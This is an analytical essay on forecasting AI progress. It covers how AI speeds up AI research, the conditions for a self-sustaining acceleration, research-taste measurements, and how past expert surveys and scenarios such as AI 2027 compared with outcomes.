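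METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, comes closest to measuring the whole programme. It found that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. If "mostly" means more than half of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 1.9. This compares the past year with a period when AI was already helping a little, so the uplift over having no AI would be somewhat larger, though it still appears to be well short of 4-fold.

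### Why faster coding is not equally fast research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most of the coding falls in the second stage. Most benchmarks of AI in research test software engineering, so they give little information about whether AI can choose a good idea or keep a large training run from going wrong. Speeding up one stage speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor, given by the partial speed-up formula. For instance, if coding took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it four times as fast, the researcher would get about 1.4 times as much done.

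Researchers who get four times as much done do not make the programme four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Someone who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for processors to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its products.

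Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with a result from economics. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, then a 1% increase in one input raises total research effort by that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that pay for researchers makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If a third is also right for research budgets, and the share stays constant, staff who become four times as productive raise research effort by a factor of

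4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6.

That is within the range implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic, although the agreement could be a coincidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could check the share by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

Some kinds of research also gain less than others from faster coding. For example, Judea Pearl proposed belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected facts, in 1982, but a 1960s mainframe or even a person with an abacus could have carried out the steps. Researchers were not waiting for faster computers or better programmers, so a forecaster who applied the same uplift to all AI research would have expected the method too early.

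However, Robert Gallager had published the same algorithm in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data, and no researcher recognised that the two were the same until 1996. An AI that could read every paper on a problem might have suggested Gallager's method decades earlier to someone working on probabilities. This would have helped researchers find ideas faster, but coding benchmarks would not have shown it.

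### When the acceleration sustains itself

A one-off speed-up is easy to put into a forecast. It is harder to allow for a speed-up that produces further speed-ups. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

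r × u × c > 1,

where r is the return to research, u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The return r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been growing about 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1. For c they use Epoch AI's data on computing power, in which 2.7 times as much training computation goes with about 6.5 more ECI points, and they assume that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient are worth the same. The condition then becomes

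u > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.154.

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show any uplift. If the uplift then rose to the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%.

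Suppose researchers make algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. With these numbers, the next model gains 6.5 points, and research effort rises by a factor of about 1.8. But with an r of 1, effort has to rise 2.7-fold to keep algorithms improving at the same rate, so progress slows unless the company adds people or computing power. The loop would sustain itself only if the staff's uplift over those 16 points had been nearly 12-fold.

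The 9% is also based on the assumption that a gain in staff productivity produces an equal gain in research effort. The last column below applies the calculation from the previous section to the case where staff account for only a third of research effort.

| Staff uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain in research effort per point, if all of it counts | If staff account for a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.7% |
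| 2-fold | 4% | 1.4% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 3% |
| 12-fold | 16% | 5% |

The first two rows use the range that METR's survey gave for value. On those figures the loop is far below the threshold.

It may also be closer, because the 9% is an average and the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. If the whole 4-fold uplift came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the value of a point has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

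The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls as r rises, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. These give thresholds of about 13% and 8%, the lower of which is below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year. If research effort still grew 3-fold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold 7%. But OpenAI's use of AI for coding suggests that effort has grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. So the conclusion that AI research is below the threshold depends on combining a middling value of r with an uplift that Cunningham and colleagues already consider too high. A forecaster can reasonably treat the conclusion as more likely than not, but the inputs are too poor to support more confidence than that.

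### What could stop the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. If half the compute used to train a model goes to steps that AI can optimise and half to steps it can't, total efficiency can at most double, however good the AI gets. Progress then slows until AI can help with the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

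Limited computing power could stop the loop sooner. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have tended to help larger models more. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which, once algorithms outgrow the available computing power, further discoveries are useless until the company buys more chips.

Experiments may also limit the acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosive acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behavior from very small ones, and they might get better at this. A training run can also take three months or more, though companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

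Naam objects that he reads the record so far as showing that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. This is the right thing to look for. If AI doubled the speed of research and then provided no further speedup, a graph of capability would become steeper once and then continue as a straight line. In a self-sustaining acceleration, it would keep getting steeper even with a fixed number of people and chips. METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic can't distinguish between the two because it averages over a whole year in which the company could also add staff and computing power. If the graph did not keep getting steeper, that would fit the calculation that the loop is below the threshold, but it would not show where the threshold lies or how soon newer models might cross it.

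### TasteVal and research judgement

If computing power for experiments is scarce, choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues left this skill, often called research taste, to later work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

In each task, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results but could not write or run the code. A second AI, the same one in every run, did the programming. This separated the quality of the experiments from skill at coding. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

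Each model's score was its *compute multiplier*, which compares how much compute an expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months).

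The sudden change is less dramatic if we compare only the final results and ignore how quickly a model reached them. By that measure, Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Both findings can be true because scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a model that is only slightly better than an expert can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. The compute multiplier is the right measure if computing power limits research, but it doesn't show that models are finding much better solutions.

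They also tested whether models could predict the score of an experiment before anyone ran it, using 1,173 experiments. The errors fell steadily from GPT-4 Turbo to the latest models, which have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the same rate, models would close 90% of the gap in late 2030. This skill saves computing power directly, and its steady improvement is some evidence that the three-month doubling does not reflect a general leap in research ability.

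Several features of the tasks probably make models look better than they would be in a real laboratory. The most important is that each task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had not done this harder version, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with them. The tasks also didn't require choosing which problem to work on. And none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, which makes this weaker evidence against the models.

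Jaffe and Sherburn then apply their measurement to Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point makes experimental computing power about 15% more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151), just under the 0.154 threshold. A fully automated laboratory would also benefit from more productive AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that such a laboratory would be self-sustaining if each ECI point made its AI researchers at least 21% more productive for the same computing power. Existing estimates of that gain range from 15% to 30%.

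This result depends on AI directing every experiment and on no research money going to people. If a third of the budget goes to people, the loop can sustain itself only with estimates in the upper half of that range, and it can't if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The estimates for 2024 suggest a laboratory roughly like this, with a large share of the budget going to staff and most research computing going to experiments. TasteVal therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration look more plausible after full automation, but it provides little evidence about whether one has begun.

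### Uplift in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds this feedback into its AI Futures Model. In the model, what happens after AI fully automates coding depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's uplift to research takes less time than the one before, even if nothing else improves. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

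Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the forecast date depends on this number. They started from the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, was using in August 2026, under which research taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. They replaced the 8 with their own figure of 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Doubling every 8 points or so | Doubling every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
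| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves by about 19 months. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the exercise as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that taste in frontier research, including the choice of problems, improves at the rate estimated from their eight tasks. Their data also do not rule out Kokotajlo's original number, since the 95% interval for their estimate is 3.1 to 8.8 points.

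A forecaster could therefore accept the TasteVal data and still keep the later date. Until now modellers had set this parameter by judgement, so even a measurement this imprecise is useful. But when varying one input within its margin of error moves a model's forecast by a year and a half, giving a single date suggests much more precision than the model has.

### Putting uplift into a forecast

A forecast has to use the uplift for the whole research programme, so Anthropic's 4-fold staff estimate and its 80% share of code are both unsuitable. A better starting point is a measured change in the pace of progress, such as the 1.9-fold figure, with an allowance for whatever AI did not cause. Without such a measurement, a forecaster can start from a survey estimate of value and reduce it to account for the share of research effort that people supply.

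The next step is to avoid counting AI's help twice. Suppose a forecaster expects research to reach a goal in three years at the average pace of the past twelve months. That pace already includes AI's help, so AI can bring the date forward only if it speeds up research more than it did over those months.

In METR's survey, the median respondent expected the value uplift to rise from 2 to 2.5 in a year, a gain of 25%. If a third of that gain reaches the programme as a whole, its pace grows by about 8% a year. The earlier formula for remaining work, T = ln(1 + kW) / k, then gives 2.7 years instead of three. The table compares this with other assumptions.

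| What happens to the pace of progress | Years to the goal |
|---|---|
| It falls by 10% a year, for example because spending slows | 3.6 |
| It stays the same | 3.0 |
| It grows by 8% a year (a third of a 25% gain) | 2.7 |
| It grows by 25% a year (all of the gain) | 2.3 |
| It grows by 54% a year, as the respondents' uplift did in the year to March 2026 | 1.9 |

Dividing three years by the present uplift of 2 would count AI's help twice and give 1.5 years, which is earlier than every row in the table.

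The rows run from just under two years to just over three and a half, and a forecast should give a range about that wide. For a goal one year away, the same assumptions give a range of just under three months. For a goal with twenty years of work left, research would never reach it under the first row's assumptions and would take about five years under the last row's. Allowing for AI uplift therefore matters most in forecasts of distant goals, where the survey answers are least likely to be a good guide to how the uplift will grow.

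The table leaves out self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate itself would rise. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all of the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else held the work back, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. If the pace rose at a steady percentage rate over that time, three years of work would take about 13 months from the date of full automation. A forecaster should give this case its own probability and state when they expect full automation. Raising the table's growth rate a little to allow for this case would give a date that is too early if the acceleration never starts and too late if it does.

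## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

If forecasters commonly assume that research tools will stay as they are, the dates they predict should tend to be too late. Many AI forecasts made since 2021 did underestimate the pace of progress. But some older forecasts were decades too early, and one well-known scenario has looked both too fast and too slow within a year.

### Benchmark scores since 2021

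In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. That month Google reported 50.3% for its model Minerva.

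In a second contest, for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 held up well. He gave a 41% chance that the top MATH score would be no higher than the actual 69.6%, and a 66% chance that the top score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, would be no higher than it turned out to be. Both results were near the middle of the range he expected, so one bad miss may have been enough to correct his forecasts.

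A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to advances that AI later made.

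| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 9% chance sometimes happens, but four such results in a row reflect poorly on the forecasts. The errors are related, though, because anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would have missed all four.

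The institute also runs a standing panel of experts, which it surveyed in November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

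However, a reader pointed out in a comment under that article that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of the 15 problems in one question set. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three problems on a single test.

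Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a survey about 2025 in which respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best model reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

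### The 32 milestones of 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), noted that respondents expected machines to reach many of these within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

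In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded the list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged that the experts had got the pace "just right". By his count, they had put six dates too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% confidence interval was that AI had still not beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

His count of dates that were too late may be slightly high. It includes two milestones that his tables for later comparisons list as not yet achieved: making a 3D model from a video and transcribing accented speech. Without them, four dates were too late and six were too early.

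How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are checked. The median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, which suggests that many respondents picked a round number. In 2023 none of those milestones could be late yet, so each counted as either early or still open. By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates will have passed, so Alexander's verdict needs rechecking.

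The largest errors since then are in mathematics. The experts' median forecast was that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the top human score was 90.

Their date for AI proving new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. A day later two organisations behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

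A strict grader might still leave the theorem milestone open. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, although Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Even so, a date forty years away now looks far too late. So do the experts' revised figures from the 2023 survey, which were 22 years for theorems of this standard and 27 years for solving a famous open problem such as this one.

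So the forecasts on the list can no longer all be called "just right". By 2023, AI had already missed the forecast dates for several games and physical tasks. It managed tasks involving text roughly on time or a few years early, and advanced mathematics decades early.

The experts of 2022 did much worse than those of 2016. AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none came later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the experts had put between four and ten years away. Some of the nine had already happened, so the experts were wrong about existing tools as well as future ones. They expected an AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

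Alexander suggests that respondents were mostly expressing how hard each task sounded, and that medium-hard tasks sounded five to ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the median predicted date moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. If he is right, much of the 2016 respondents' success was luck, because the same habit produced bad dates in the next survey.

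### When machines will do every task better

Respondents to the same surveys estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are those by which the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance. The last column shows the answers to a similar question about automating every occupation.

| Survey carried out | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
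|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059, later recalculated as 2060 | about 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, when the answers were already well over a year old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 10% of the invited researchers replied and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample.

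Small changes in wording greatly change the answers. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the last survey's dates for the two are 56 years apart. In 2023 some respondents gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance, and others gave the probability for set years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first method produced a date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away. We can therefore learn more from the change between surveys than from any single date.

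That 19-year shift in about eight years shows that researchers now think their predecessors' date was too late. It doesn't prove the earlier dates wrong, since nobody has built such machines yet. Forecasts haven't always moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972, which used varying definitions. Most had given dates between 2035 and 2050, but those since 2016 mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2070. The latest date, 2042, is back in the older range.

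Zhang and colleagues also ran their own survey in 2019. Its forecast was 2060 for an easier goal, machines that beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. They also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original question again, and the group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it shows no sign that people were gradually realizing they had underestimated the pace of progress.

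Some dates on the forecasting site Metaculus have also stayed about the same or moved later. One question asks when a single AI will pass a set of tests that include the SAT, a video game and a Turing test, in which the AI must pass for a human. Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI forecasts reports that the median was 2028 in October 2022, after moving several years closer during that year. In July 2026, Metaculus's question list gave a median of August 2028, almost unchanged after almost four years of fast progress. On a harder version that includes assembling a Lego set, the median moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. If the forecasters had steadily underrated future tools, they should have had to keep moving their dates earlier.

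### Why forecasts can come out too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. By 1985, computers were far better than those Simon had used, but they were nowhere near doing every job.

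Simon's and Minsky's dates don't show whether they allowed for better computers, because they underestimated the remaining work by so much. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 20 years of work remain at today's pace, when the true figure is 200, and better tools speed up research by 3% a year. If the forecaster ignores better tools and predicts 20 years, the goal will actually take 65. The forecast is 45 years too early, even though ignoring better tools would by itself make it too late. Comparing the forecast with the outcome shows only the combined effect of the two errors.

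One reason people underestimate remaining work is the *planning fallacy*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for the tendency to expect our own projects to go faster than they do, even when we know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their predictions for the case where everything went badly averaged 49 days. The usual explanation is that people imagine carrying out the steps of a plan and leave out the interruptions and mistakes that delayed them last time. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial made a related error when they expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

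The planning fallacy moves forecast dates earlier, while the fixed-tools assumption moves them later. Which has more effect may depend on whether the forecaster has a plan. An engineer who can list the remaining steps will tend to underestimate how long they will take, but a researcher who has no idea how to build AGI has no steps to underestimate and may judge by how hard the work feels. The evidence for the planning fallacy comes mostly from people predicting their own work, so it applies better to a company promising its next product than to a researcher predicting what the whole field will do.

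Forecasters may also be unusually optimistic about AI progress. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to choose a career in it, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. Their combined forecast would then be too early even if their knowledge didn't bias them in either direction. In a collection of public predictions, people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than outsiders. Since most published predictions came from AGI and other AI researchers, AI Impacts concluded that the average was probably too early by decades.

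AI Impacts acknowledges that the gap could also exist because people working on AGI know more about it. Later results partly support this. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts were more optimistic about AI than the superforecasters, which fits the selection argument, but they were also more accurate on all four AI questions. In Steinhardt's contests, however, the experts were less accurate than the forecasters because they expected even less progress. Optimists may well be more likely to enter the field, but the experts still underestimated progress on recent benchmarks.

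### AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, assumed that AI would speed up AI research, with companies fully automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten article by one of the scenario's authors, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year for such a leap, but his median had moved to 2028, and the other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The article therefore describes the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". By the authors' own estimate, progress would probably be slower than the scenario, with about a one-in-five chance that it would be faster.

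In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. They calculated a pace of progress for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. A preliminary update in July 2026, with more data, raised it to about 0.75.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Growth in METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was roughly on schedule (1.04 times the predicted pace) compared with a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but about a third too slow (0.66 times) compared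 with the published curve, which contained an error.

The uplift from AI to AI research matters most for a question about tools, and it was well behind the scenario's prediction. In a comment included in Second Thoughts, a critic says that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to their starting point. They had since lowered their estimate of the uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was close to their original estimate for the beginning.

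Their forecasts changed accordingly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model, largely because they now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

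The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, if METR was right. That was five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless companies deliberately slow down.

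This reversal depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate, and it guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. At the low end, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.24. A fast year at one company also doesn't show that the scenario as a whole was right. But AI 2027 is no longer a safe example of forecasters predicting overly fast progress because they allowed for better tools.

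### What a missed date can show

A forecaster can predict a result too late by expecting too little investment, underrating the effect of larger models or not foreseeing a new method. Investment, model size and new methods all contributed to Minerva's result on MATH. Google took a very large language model, trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it work through each problem many times and give its most common answer. A forecaster could have known that researchers' tools would improve without expecting any of these developments.

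The size of the miss is also evidence against the assumption of fixed tools as its main cause. The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 percentage points in a year, and the gain was over 43. If better tools steadily raised the pace of research until it was 30% faster at the end of the year, total progress would be only about 15% greater than at a constant pace. Points on a test don't represent equal amounts of work, but no plausible adjustment for that turns a 15% difference into a sevenfold one. The fixed-tools assumption causes the largest errors in forecasts that span decades, so a one-year forecast is a poor place to look for its effects.

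The 2022 tournament allows a rough check on whether forecasters underrate technical progress in general. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Engineers in these fields also had improving tools, so if forecasters generally ignored better tools, these forecasts should have been too pessimistic as well. Two questions can't settle the matter, and energy prices and subsidies affected the results, but the errors suggest that the forecasters missed something particular to AI, such as the rapid growth in spending.

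Comparing forecasters with simple rules also didn't show that they failed to allow for steady progress. Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, a rule that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters, but so did a rule that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which assuming no change works well.

A miss can be attributed to tools only if the forecast gives a separate figure for their effect. Lifland and colleagues gave one, the speed-up from AI, and if METR's estimate is right, they set it much too low for November 2026. They did expect tools to improve, and their model had AI speeding up research at a growing rate, but they underestimated how soon this would happen.

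## Whether AGI forecasters ignore improving tools

A missed date doesn't show which errors in the forecast caused it, so we have to look at forecasters' reasoning to find out whether they ignore better tools. Yudkowsky's evidence was that he had never read an article in which a sceptic considered this bias and tried to correct for it. This is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on how often sceptics who had corrected for the bias would say so.

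Suppose forecasters who ignore improving tools never mention them, and four in five of those who allow for them don't say so in a popular article. If an article doesn't mention tools, the odds that its writer ignored them are multiplied by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability from 50% to about 56%. Leaving tools out of a technical report is stronger evidence, because the report is meant to justify the forecast date. If only one in ten forecasters who allow for tools would leave this out of a report, the omission raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

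On the same assumptions, if every sceptic allowed for better tools, ten articles in a row would not mention them 11% of the time. If half did, this would happen 35% of the time. So Yudkowsky had a fair reason to doubt that all sceptics make the correction, but only a weak reason to think that most don't. He doesn't say how many articles he had read.

An anecdote in the same essay suggests a different explanation. At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that most claims that AGI is near or far away don't come from any model of future progress. If he is right, these researchers had not assumed that tools would stay the same, because they had not estimated anything.

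People who build forecasting models have since accounted for improving tools. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and how far better algorithms would reduce that amount. Even with this allowance, her median date for AGI was 2050, thirty years away, so a late date does not by itself show that a forecaster ignored better tools. Two later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's, also include the speed-up from automating AI research. But people who publish models are unusually explicit about their assumptions, and we can infer little from them about the laboratory heads Yudkowsky had in mind.

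### Hanson's division

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked how far his old field had come. He had worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, and he guessed that in the areas he knew best, researchers had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in m years and keeps the same pace, it needs another

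m × (1 − f) / f

years. Covering 5% in twenty years leaves 380 years to go, and covering 10% leaves 180.

Hanson asked about 15 experts the question between 2012 and 2017, mostly in conversation at conferences and private events. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can define a field by its successes. The table gives six of the answers and the years left, calculated from the formula.

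| Expert and year | Field | Progress in 20 years | Years left | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | None |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
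| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last five years |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculates a median of 372 years from 2020 for the whole group. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly this figure, because it implies 380 years from 2012, eight of which had passed by 2020. An answer of 6% would have given 305 years, so the median is much less precise than it looks. Hanson claimed only that, if the pace did not change, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

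His method assumes a constant pace of progress, but it allows for tools to improve. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years his experts looked back on. If AI still advanced at a steady pace, the problems must have become harder about as fast as the tools improved. Continuing at that pace for 372 years would then require computing power per dollar to grow a thousandfold another 18.6 times, a factor of about 10^56.

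That is far more than AI should need if computing power is the constraint. Erdil's upper limit for all the computation in evolution is 10^45 operations. With growth of a thousandfold every twenty years, going from 10^30 to 10^45 would take a century. This calculation doesn't apply if progress in AI depends on a missing idea instead.

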